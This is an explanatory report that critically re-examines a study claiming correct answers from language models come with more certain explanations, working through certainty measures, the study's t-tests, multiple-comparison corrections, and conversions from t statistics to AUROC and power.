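# Are correct answers from language models accompanied by more certain explanations than wrong answers?

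## What do "correct answer" and "certain explanation" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people use one as a chatbot, which answers their questions and usually gives some reasons. Those reasons can sound sure or doubtful, and researchers have tried to measure this certainty numerically, hoping that it would help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) reported in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* that correct answers do come with more certain explanations. Researchers have several ways to mark answers as right or wrong and several ways to score the certainty of explanations, and testing the claim requires one of each.

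### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Tanneru and colleagues use this school problem in their prompts: Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, and Jake has 17, so how many does Steven have? Suppose the model has written "Steven has 17" and now gives a plus sign probability 0.9 and a minus sign 0.1. (These probabilities are invented, as are those below.) In about nine runs out of ten, the model continues with 17 + 11 = 28, which is right. In the other run, it continues with 17 − 11 = 6, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and 6 is by far the most likely continuation of "17 − 11 =".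 The question is the same in every run, but the random choice of one token changes both the explanation and the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the plus and minus signs keep their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.99 and 0.01, and at T = 2 they become 0.75 and 0.25. As T approaches 0, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time, so repeated runs come out almost identical. Any study that measures how well repeated explanations agree therefore has to report its temperature.

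A chain of thought is an explanation that the model writes step by step before its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) notes that models write one mainly because it improves their performance. The steps can affect the answer because the model computes it from text that includes them, whereas reasons written after the answer cannot affect it. Both kinds count as explanations here, whether or not they are faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

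### Marking the answer

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. For arithmetic word problems, marking means comparing one number with the key. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right about half the time, so a fair number of the answers marked correct are lucky guesses. Free-text answers are harder to mark. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes a common solution, which is to count an answer as correct if its overlap with a reference text passes some threshold. The paper's example of an overlap score is Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "Steven has 28 peaches", the answer "Steven does not have 28 peaches" shares three of its four words, so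 a lenient threshold can mark the answer correct even though it contradicts the reference.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. If a model answers such a question correctly and explains its answer with justified certainty, the answer is recorded as a confident error.

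A correct answer can rest on a bad explanation, so marking the answer doesn't assess the explanation. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of schoolwork, describes how some students work out (−8) − (−5). They reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the result is negative, so they answer −3. This is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which happens to be correct.

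Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary with the standard used. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to competition mathematics problems and judged it sound in 49.6% of cases. Yeadon and colleagues used newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and found a false step in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers. A difference in grading rules probably explains part of the gap, because *Right Is Not Enough* faulted incomplete reasoning, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error. They did count any false step, even if the answer did not depend on it, so some of the 24 solutions may still contain a valid argument.

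Having another model check the reasoning does not obviously help. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three models judged chains of thought in which the researchers had changed a number in the middle but left the final answer correct. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of these chains, the same rates as for unaltered ones. When the researchers changed only the final answer, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. So "correct" in this literature nearly always describes only the final answer.

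### Scoring the explanation

Suppose the model explains the peach problem in three steps: Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven; Jake has 17 peaches; so Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches. How certain is that explanation?

**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Tanneru and colleagues ask the model for a percentage after every step and another for the final answer. In their sample reply, every figure is 100%, which gives a score of 1.0. This measure is easy to collect but coarse. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models favour multiples of five. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request.

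**Hedges** are unprompted signs of doubt in the text, such as "I think" or "might". The three steps contain none, so they get the top score. "Steven probably has 28" would score lower, though how much lower depends on the reader. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used a second language model as the reader. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence each phrase could express, and for English phrases the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Scoring hedges requires only the text. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made limited use of hedging, and if a model rarely hedges, the lack of a hedge is weak evidence of certainty.

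**Explanation agreement** takes more work to measure. The researcher asks the same question again, or a reworded version, and compares the new explanations with the first. Tanneru and colleagues use a separate model to check whether a step in one explanation and a step in another imply each other. The score for a pair of explanations is the share of all their steps that have a counterpart in the other explanation.

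Suppose three of five new runs repeat the original and score 1.0 each. The fourth is terse: Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake, and 17 + 11 = 28, so Steven has 28. Both of its steps match steps in the original, and two of the original's three steps match steps in it, so 4 of the 5 steps match and the score is 0.8. The fifth run sampled the minus sign. Its first two steps match the original's but its third does not, so 4 of the 6 steps match and the score is 0.67. The mean over the five runs is 0.89. The wrong run lowered the mean only a little more than the terse one did, because most of an explanation like this restates the question.

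Many studies compare only the final answers, which is easier. Four of the five new runs end in 28, so answer agreement is 0.8. For answers in words, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that exact matching understates agreement when the same answer is phrased differently. Both kinds of agreement can be measured on any model that outsiders can query, but they require running the model several times instead of once.

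**Token-level certainty** is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens at each position in the text. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions, all of which score how concentrated these probabilities are at each position and then average the scores over the text. The simplest version uses the logarithm of the highest probability at each position. For example, if the highest probabilities for the five tokens of "17 + 11 = 28" are 0.96, 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 0.97.

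The wrong step, "17 − 11 = 6", also scores 0.97 if the later positions are just as concentrated, because the highest probability at the second position is still the plus sign's 0.90, whichever sign the software drew. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a similar measure that averages the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear. This measure gives the wrong step 0.62, because the minus sign had a probability of only 0.1. People call both measures token probability, but only the second scores the wrong step lower than the correct one.

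So one correct explanation scored 1.0, the top of the hedge scale, 0.89 and 0.97. The measures can differ much more on harder questions, because each is affected by things other than certainty. In the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, digits, symbols and formatting had higher token-level certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a split word had higher certainty than the first piece. An explanation with more arithmetic and less prose will tend to score higher for that reason alone. Terranova and colleagues think average token probability in free text reflects fluency. Explanation agreement will be high if the model repeats the same misreading on every run. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that stated confidence, hedging and token probability are not interchangeable, since a model can do well on one and badly on another.

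Researchers' access to a model also limits which kind of certainty they can measure. Token-level certainty requires the model's probabilities, and companies increasingly withhold them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and with reasoning on they must remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from their requests. They can still ask a question ten times, but they cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a model that always thinks before it answers and returns empty thinking text by default. An outside researcher who scores "the explanation" may therefore be scoring only the reasons in the visible reply, not the chain of thought. Because companies often withhold probabilities, studies of token-level certainty tend to use open, downloadable models, which are mostly smaller.

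### Three claims about the same scores

Whichever measure a study uses, it produces scores for both correct and wrong answers. "Correct answers have more certain explanations" can mean that correct answers score higher on average, that the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, or that an answer with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

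The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most pairs compare answers to different questions, so a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can still get a high AUROC.

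Calibration is how closely a confidence level matches the share of answers at that level that are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it holds.

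Here are three invented scores for the same eight answers, half of them correct, with bins 0.1 wide.

| Score | Four correct answers | Four wrong answers | Mean, correct / wrong | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.91, 0.45 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
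| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With score A, the correct answers average 0.11 higher, so a paper could truthfully report that they are more certain. But if each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the correct answer scores higher in only eight of the sixteen pairs, which is what guessing would achieve. The whole difference in averages comes from one wrong answer that scores 0.45. Without it, the other three wrong answers average 0.96, which is higher than the average for the correct ones. The scores are also useless as probabilities, because seven answers score 0.90 or more and average about 0.95, but only four of those seven are right.

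Score B has a smaller difference between the averages, 0.04, but ranks the answers perfectly. A threshold of 0.96 would catch every error, but a reader who didn't know this and took the scores at face value would think all eight answers were nearly sure to be right. AUROC cannot detect this overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC. Score C is a small example of the opposite case they describe, in which a model always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

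Ranking and calibration can also move in opposite directions in real models. Terranova and colleagues compared open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. They scored answers to multiple-choice questions by token probability and by answer agreement. Tuning generally improved ranking on both measures but made calibration worse. It generally improved calibration for stated confidence and for answers that the researchers had asked the models to hedge.

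## What did the original study do and find?

Sree Harsha Tanneru, Chirag Agarwal and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University did the study in 2023. They first presented it as a spotlight at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *Uncertainty In Natural Language Explanations Of Large Language Models*. A longer version followed in 2024 at the AISTATS conference. Other researchers had already measured how certain models' answers were, and Tanneru and colleagues wanted to do the same for models' explanations. They also wanted measures that needed only the model's text, because outsiders had no access to the internal workings of the best commercial models.

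### Models, questions and explanations

The study used InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They are far behind current models, so the numbers below apply to an early generation of chatbots.

The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain arithmetic word problems with numerical answers, like the one about Jake's peaches. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In Sports Understanding, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Questions in these last two benchmarks have only two possible answers.

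The models gave two kinds of explanation: a chain of thought, written as numbered steps, and a ranked list of the words in the question that mattered most for the answer. To compare two lists, the researchers took the top three words of each and calculated the share that held the same position in both. If one list reads "Jake, Steven, peaches" and another "Steven, Jake, peaches", only "peaches" is in the same place, so the agreement is one third. The study compared correct and wrong answers only for chains of thought, so the rest of this section is about those.

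### Two ways to ask again

Besides stated confidence, the study used two versions of explanation agreement, which it calls probing. They differ in what changes between runs.

In **sample probing**, InstructGPT rewrote each question in ten ways meant to keep its meaning, and the model under test explained its answer to each version. The idea is that a model that understands a problem well should reason the same way however the problem is worded. The paper doesn't give the temperature for these runs. If it was well above zero, some of the disagreement between explanations came from random token sampling rather than the rewording.

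**Model probing** keeps the question the same and relies on the randomness in the model's output. The researchers asked each question five times at temperature 1, the default setting, and compared the explanations. The two methods' names are easy to mix up because model probing is the one that draws repeated samples from the model, while "sample" in the other name refers to the question.

### The agreement formula

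Both kinds of probing need a number for how well two chains of thought agree. Call the chains A and B, with N_A and N_B steps. The study defines their agreement as

$$\mathrm{CoTA}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N_A+N_B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_A}\max_{j}E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_B}\max_{i}E(a_i,b_j)\right)$$

Here E(a, b) is 1 if steps a and b entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other, and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts the steps of A that have at least one match in B, and the second counts the steps of B that have at least one match in A. Dividing by the total number of steps gives a score between 0 and 1.

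In the peach problem, the original explanation (A) has three steps and the terse one (B) has two. Two steps of A and both steps of B have a match in the other explanation, so the agreement is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8.

The researchers matched the steps using DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. They rounded its output to 0 or 1 so that the score would not depend on how well calibrated DeBERTa's confidence was. As a side effect, contradictory and irrelevant steps both score 0. If B had ended with "17 − 11 = 6", that step would have scored the same as a remark about the price of peaches.

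The paper calls the average over all the new explanations the "uncertainty" of the original one, although a higher value means that the explanations agree more and so the model is more certain. Elsewhere the paper calls it a confidence score. This report calls it explanation agreement.

### Results

Stated confidence averaged 94.46% over the two kinds of explanation and the five benchmarks, and was 100% in most cases. It was somewhat lower on StrategyQA and Sports Understanding than on arithmetic, but still close to 100%, with little spread. Tanneru and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell which explanations to trust if the model gives them all the same figure. That is true of identical figures, but figures that are all high can still rank answers well if they are slightly lower for wrong answers, and the paper does not report whether they were.

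Explanation agreement varied more and is the basis for the claim examined in this report. Under the heading "Correct answers have more certain explanations", the paper plots the distribution of GPT-3.5's agreement scores, distinguishing correct from wrong answers. Correct answers had higher scores when averaged over the two kinds of probing and the five benchmarks. The paper says this fits the general expectation that models explain themselves more reliably when they are right. It also reports that more certain explanations tended to be more faithful.

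The appendix has a table of twenty t-tests comparing the average agreement of correct and wrong answers, one for each combination of two models, five benchmarks and two kinds of probing. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. Here, a positive t means that correct answers had the higher average agreement. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least that far from zero if there were no difference. Results with p below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, are in bold.

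| Benchmark | Probing | GPT-3.5: t | GPT-3.5: p | InstructGPT: t | InstructGPT: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Sample | −0.0977 | 0.9224 | 1.5694 | 0.1198 |
| GSM8K | Model | 0.7400 | 0.4611 | **3.2404** | **0.0016** |
| SVAMP | Sample | 1.7913 | 0.0763 | **2.6388** | **0.0097** |
| SVAMP | Model | 1.2307 | 0.2214 | 0.7660 | 0.4455 |
| ASDiv | Sample | 1.3031 | 0.1959 | **3.7558** | **0.0003** |
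| ASDiv | Model | 1.7922 | 0.0765 | **5.1783** | **below 0.0001** |
| StrategyQA | Sample | −0.2752 | 0.7838 | −0.1642 | 0.8699 |
| StrategyQA | Model | −0.9779 | 0.3305 | −0.1015 | 0.9194 |
| Sports Understanding | Sample | 1.3941 | 0.1665 | −0.8499 | 0.3975 |
| Sports Understanding | Model | 1.0851 | 0.2806 | 0.6971 | 0.4874 |

In fourteen of the twenty tests, the difference is in the same direction as the headline finding. In the other six, which include all four tests on StrategyQA, it is in the opposite direction. Only four results have p below 0.05, even before correcting for running twenty tests, and all four come from InstructGPT on arithmetic.

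The figure illustrating the headline claim shows GPT-3.5, which has no significant results. The figure isn't wrong, because the claim is about an average over all ten differences, and seven of GPT-3.5's are positive. But chance could easily have produced each of them. The figure's caption refers to the table, but the main text doesn't discuss whether any of the differences are significant. The table also omits the average scores and the numbers of correct and wrong answers, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

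The table leaves out GPT-4, the strongest of the three models. The paper shows GPT-4's agreement scores only in two appendix figures, both for GSM8K.

### Robustness checks

Tanneru and colleagues then varied five parts of the method. In the workshop version, they varied the number of paraphrases, the number of repeated samples and the choice of model. In the published version, they also varied the temperature and the program that matches steps.

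The first two checks used InstructGPT on ASDiv and Sports Understanding. As the number of paraphrases grew, the average agreement levelled off, and the researchers took this as support for using ten. The number of repeated samples made little difference to the average. This is expected, because averaging over more runs of the same kind makes each question's score less noisy without pushing it up or down. Neither check covered the gap between correct and wrong answers, which the main finding depends on.

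The check on models did compare the gap across InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, and the paper states that the trend held for all three under both kinds of probing. This seems inconsistent with the table, where GPT-3.5 has t = −0.0977 for sample probing on GSM8K. Average agreement was therefore slightly lower for its correct answers than for its wrong ones, though a gap this small is best described as no difference. There is no test for GPT-4 to compare with the figure.

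Explanation agreement depends on temperature, so the researchers tried 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Correct answers had higher agreement each time. But the researchers ran this check only with InstructGPT on ASDiv, the pair with the largest t statistic in the table (5.18, under model probing). A gap that large at temperature 1 was likely to survive moderate changes in temperature. The check would have been more informative on GPT-3.5, or on StrategyQA, where the gap was missing.

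For the last check, the researchers replaced the program that matches steps, trying RoBERTa, BART and three sizes of DeBERTa on the three arithmetic benchmarks. The agreement scores had nearly the same distribution with each, so the results probably don't depend on a quirk of one program. The raw outputs of the two programs they examined also clustered near 0 and 1, so rounding them lost little information. These checks don't show that the matches were correct, because the five programs do the same task and could share a weakness. For example, all of them might count "17 + 11 = 28" and "17 − 11 = 6" as a match. A person reading a few hundred pairs of steps could have settled this, but the paper describes no such check.

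### Weak points in the design

Even with perfect matching, the formula ignores the order of the steps. If a second explanation contained the three steps about the peaches in reverse, the agreement would be 1. This rarely matters in arithmetic. It matters more on a question like the one about Aristotle, where a model that started from the conclusion and then looked for facts to support it would get the same score as one that reasoned from the facts. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, object that methods of this kind treat an explanation as unstructured text and so miss leaps in logic. They instead have the model split the question into smaller questions, answer each one and show which answers depend on which others. This produces a graph for each explanation, and they compare two explanations by how much one graph would have to change to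 match the other. They tested this measure against faithfulness, not against right and wrong answers, so it remains unclear whether keeping the order would have changed the original study's main finding.

A second weakness is that steps that only restate the question match easily, as they did in the peach problem. Suppose two explanations each contain r restated facts and c calculations, and they disagree on every calculation. Their agreement is still r/(r + c). With two restated facts and one calculation, agreement cannot fall below 2/3 as long as the model copies the facts correctly. With three calculations and no restated facts, it can fall to 0. So part of the variation in scores reflects how much of the question a model repeats before it starts calculating.

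The formula can also be too strict. If a new run solves the peach problem in one line, 17 + 11 = 28, and the program matches that line only with the last step of the original explanation, one step of each has a match and the agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. That is lower than the 0.67 for the run that subtracted and got the wrong answer, 6. Optional remarks can also lower the agreement. Da and colleagues give the example of a model that has to work out the season in Canada when it is summer in Australia, and may also discuss why the seasons differ. If it does so in only one of two runs, the agreement drops, though the model may be just as sure of the answer.

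Sample probing has its own problem, which is that the paraphrases may not change much. The paper prints all ten paraphrases of one GSM8K question, about how many signatures two sisters need to collect to reach their goal. All ten reword only the final question, for example by replacing "collect" with "gather" or "acquire", or "how many" with "what is the number of". The three paraphrases printed for the peach problem also reword only the final question, leaving "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" unchanged. A model is most likely to go wrong on that sentence, by subtracting 11 when it should add. Rewording it as "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake" would have tested the model's grasp of the problem, which asking "How many peaches does Steven possess?" hardly does.

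But some of the small changes may alter the meaning. One version of the question refers to the "total number" of signatures that the sisters need to collect, and another to the "sum". A model could take either to mean the whole target rather than the signatures still missing. Its reasoning would then differ because the question appeared to have changed, but the score would count the difference as uncertainty. The paper doesn't describe any check that InstructGPT's paraphrases kept the meaning.

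The study's most important gap is that it doesn't compare explanation agreement with answer agreement. Every new explanation came with a new answer, so the researchers could have counted how often the answers agreed without generating anything more. If two runs end in different answers, their explanations will usually differ in at least one step, so explanation agreement partly measures answer agreement. That might be the only reason correct answers scored higher. Without the comparison, the study can't show that reading the explanations adds anything to counting the answers. In the peach problem, counting would have done better, because it gives 0 to the run that ended in 6 and 1 to the one-line run that ended in 28.

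A later paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), makes a comparison of this kind. It tested the same agreement formula on four newer models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks of factual questions and reading comprehension. As in the original model probing, it drew five samples per question at temperature 1. The AUROC of explanation agreement averaged 0.70 and was above 0.5 for every combination of model and benchmark. These results support the headline claim better than the original table does, at least for factual questions.

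But eleven methods that compare the sampled answers averaged between 0.76 and 0.78. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far the samples contradict the model's answer, beat explanation agreement on all twelve combinations. Wang and Zhang think the step matching is probably too strict, since two explanations can support the same conclusion but differ in many steps.

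## What do its statistical tests show?

A t-test can show whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce. It does not directly show how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones, but readers can estimate this roughly from the t statistic if they know how many answers were correct. Tanneru and colleagues reported only the t statistics and p-values. All other figures below about their data are this report's own calculations from those numbers.

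### One row, step by step

On ASDiv with model probing, GPT-3.5 has t = 1.79 and p = 0.0765, and InstructGPT has t = 5.18 and p below 0.0001.

The null hypothesis of each test is that correct and wrong answers have the same average agreement across a much larger, imaginary population of questions similar to the 100 in the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as a random draw from such a population. Even if the two averages are equal in the population, a sample of 100 questions will nearly always show some gap.

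The t statistic compares the observed gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_C-\bar{x}_W}{s\sqrt{1/n_C+1/n_W}}$$

Here x̄ is a group's average score and n is the number of answers in it, with C for correct and W for wrong. The pooled standard deviation, s, measures how widely scores spread around their own group's average. The following example uses values invented to match GPT-3.5's result: 75 correct answers average 0.72, 25 wrong answers average 0.60, and s is 0.29. The square root is 0.231, so the standard error is 0.29 × 0.231 = 0.067, and t = 0.12/0.067 = 1.79. With the same spread and group sizes, InstructGPT's t of 5.18 would require a gap of 0.35 between the averages.

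Repeated samples of questions from a population with no gap would produce t statistics that form a bell curve around 0. The p-value is the share of these at least as far from 0, in either direction, as the observed t statistic. That share is nearly 8% for 1.79 and less than one in 10,000 for 5.18.

The calculation behind p = 0.0765 assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the result does not mean that the hypothesis has a 7.65% chance of being true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and other professionals interpret such results. They found that this misreading and others were widespread, even among people with a lot of statistical training.

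A p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no gap, either. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.01 to 0.25. This just includes zero, but a true gap of 0.24, twice the observed one, would fit the data exactly as well as a gap of zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value often means only that the data cannot distinguish between many competing hypotheses. GPT-3.5's result on this row is inconclusive in this way.

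### Twenty tests at once

If there is no real difference, a single test still has a 5% chance of giving p below 0.05. The chance of at least one such false alarm grows with the number of tests. *P values and the search for significance*, a statistics column for scientists, gives the example of testing ten unrelated measurements as predictors of blood pressure. The chance that at least one looks significant is 40%. With twenty independent tests, it is 64%.

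The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Three results fall below that threshold, all for InstructGPT on arithmetic: ASDiv with model probing (p < 0.0001), ASDiv with sample probing (p = 0.0003) and GSM8K with model probing (p = 0.0016). The fourth bold result in the table, SVAMP with sample probing, does not (p = 0.0097).

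Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The same three results pass, and the fourth fails again because 0.0097 is well above 0.05/17 = 0.0029. Corrections like these commonly remove a result or two. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared the accuracy of six small models in all 15 possible pairs. Five differences had p below 0.05, and three of them remained significant under either correction.

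The twenty tests are not independent. Both kinds of probing use the same questions, so an unlucky draw of questions could produce a false alarm in both. Both corrections are valid however the tests are related, but the chance of at least one false alarm without correction is no longer 64%. In a simulation with six related tests and no real differences, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false alarm in 19% of runs, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

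The direction of the differences also provides evidence. A two-sided sign test, which assumes that the differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, gives a probability of 0.12 for a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6. When related tests tend to agree in sign, uneven splits occur more often by chance, so the result is somewhat less surprising than 0.12 suggests.

Counting signs or significant results discards most of the information in the t statistics. Greenland and colleagues give an example of five studies that each have p = 0.10, so none is significant, but together they give p = 0.01. Something similar may be true of GPT-3.5, whose ten t statistics add up to 7.99. If there were no real differences, each would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, and the sum of ten independent ones would have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. The observed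 sum is 2.5 times that, which gives p = 0.01. If the two kinds of probing always gave the same t on a benchmark, the standard deviation of the sum would be √20, or 4.47, and p would be 0.07. The correct p-value is probably between these two.

There is some evidence for the main claim in GPT-3.5, although no single test shows it. The evidence is strong for InstructGPT. Its ten statistics add up to 16.73, which gives p of about 0.0002 even under the less favourable assumption.

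The tests also don't establish that the relation holds for InstructGPT but not for GPT-3.5. On SVAMP with sample probing, InstructGPT's t of 2.64 is significant and GPT-3.5's 1.79 is not. But if both models had the same numbers of right and wrong answers and their results were independent, a test of the difference between the two would give p = 0.55. The contrast between kinds of question is more striking. Eleven of the twelve differences on arithmetic are positive, compared with three of the eight on StrategyQA and Sports Understanding. This split was found by looking at the results, so confirming it would require new data.

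### From t to AUROC

Even if the gap is real, its usefulness depends on how much the scores for correct and wrong answers overlap, and the size of the raw gap is a poor measure of that overlap. In the earlier example with invented scores, B had a smaller gap than A but ranked the answers far better.

Cohen's d measures the gap in units of the pooled standard deviation. It is 0.60 for score A and 4.9 for score B. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for getting it from a t statistic:

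$$d=t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_C}+\frac{1}{n_W}}$$

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d also determines the AUROC. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) derive the relation in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The √2 appears because AUROC depends on the difference between two randomly chosen scores, one from each group, and that difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

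These formulas require the numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the table below uses three assumed splits of the 100 questions.

| Assumed split, correct / wrong | t = 1.79: d | t = 1.79: AUROC | t = 5.18: d | t = 5.18: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.73 | 0.89 |

With the 75/25 split, InstructGPT's best result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. One of GPT-3.5's best results corresponds to 0.61, which is not much better than guessing.

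These estimates are also imprecise. For the same split, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.69 to 0.88 for InstructGPT and 0.49 to 0.73 for GPT-3.5. The 0.80 estimate also corresponds to the largest of twenty t statistics, 5.18. The largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so 0.80 is probably too high even for InstructGPT on ASDiv.

The formula also assumes that scores follow bell curves. Austin and Steyerberg tested their formulas on simulated data with several other shapes and found them reasonably accurate, though less so for very lopsided distributions. When they used the ages of real heart attack patients to predict who would die within 30 days, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.760, and the actual value was 0.759. But explanation agreement cannot exceed 1, and if a model repeats itself often, many scores will be at or near that limit. A few very low scores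 can then make the formula's result badly wrong. For score A, it gives 0.66 when the true AUROC is 0.50, solely because of one wrong answer with a score of 0.45. Tanneru and colleagues had the individual scores and could have calculated the AUROC directly.

### How many questions would be enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Lakens cites 0.80 as the generally accepted minimum. For a difference of d = 0.4, close to what GPT-3.5's t of 1.79 suggests, a test with 75 correct and 25 wrong answers has a power of only about 0.4. With the same proportion of correct answers, a power of 0.80 would require about 260 questions, or about 500 if the result also had to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

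The required number of questions rises as models improve, because the size of the smaller group, the wrong answers, limits the test's power. For the same power, the test would need about 550 questions if the model answers 90% correctly and about 5,000 if it answers 99% correctly. A researcher who tests a current model on an old arithmetic benchmark may get too few wrong answers.

These figures are useful for planning a new study, but they do not add to the evidence from the old one. Greenland and colleagues warn that power calculated from an observed effect is just the p-value in another form. They also point out that even well-powered studies will often seem to disagree. If two studies of a real effect each have a power of 0.80, there is a 32% chance that only one will be significant.

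A very large study has the opposite problem. Suppose someone tests 10,000 questions, 7,500 of them answered correctly, and finds d = 0.1. Then t is about 4.3 and p is about 0.00002, which passes any of the thresholds above. But the AUROC is only 0.53, which means that a user shown one right answer and one wrong answer would pick the right one 53% of the time by choosing the one with the more certain explanation. For a given d, t grows with the square root of the number of questions, while a larger sample only makes the estimates of d and AUROC more precise.

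Studies that scan the whole genome for variants associated with a disease have found significant variants that were of little use for predicting who would become ill. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) discusses why, and also shows that good predictors are not always statistically significant. So p-values are no basis for choosing between two certainty measures, particularly if the p-values come from studies of different sizes.

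### Which test fits which question?

The formula for t above uses one pooled standard deviation for both groups. Most of the p-values in the table match a pooled test on 100 answers, so Tanneru and colleagues probably used one. The pooled test assumes that scores for correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. The textbook chapter *Two-Sample t Test and t Interval Based on Two Independent Samples* describes it as slightly more powerful but valid only when the two spreads are close.

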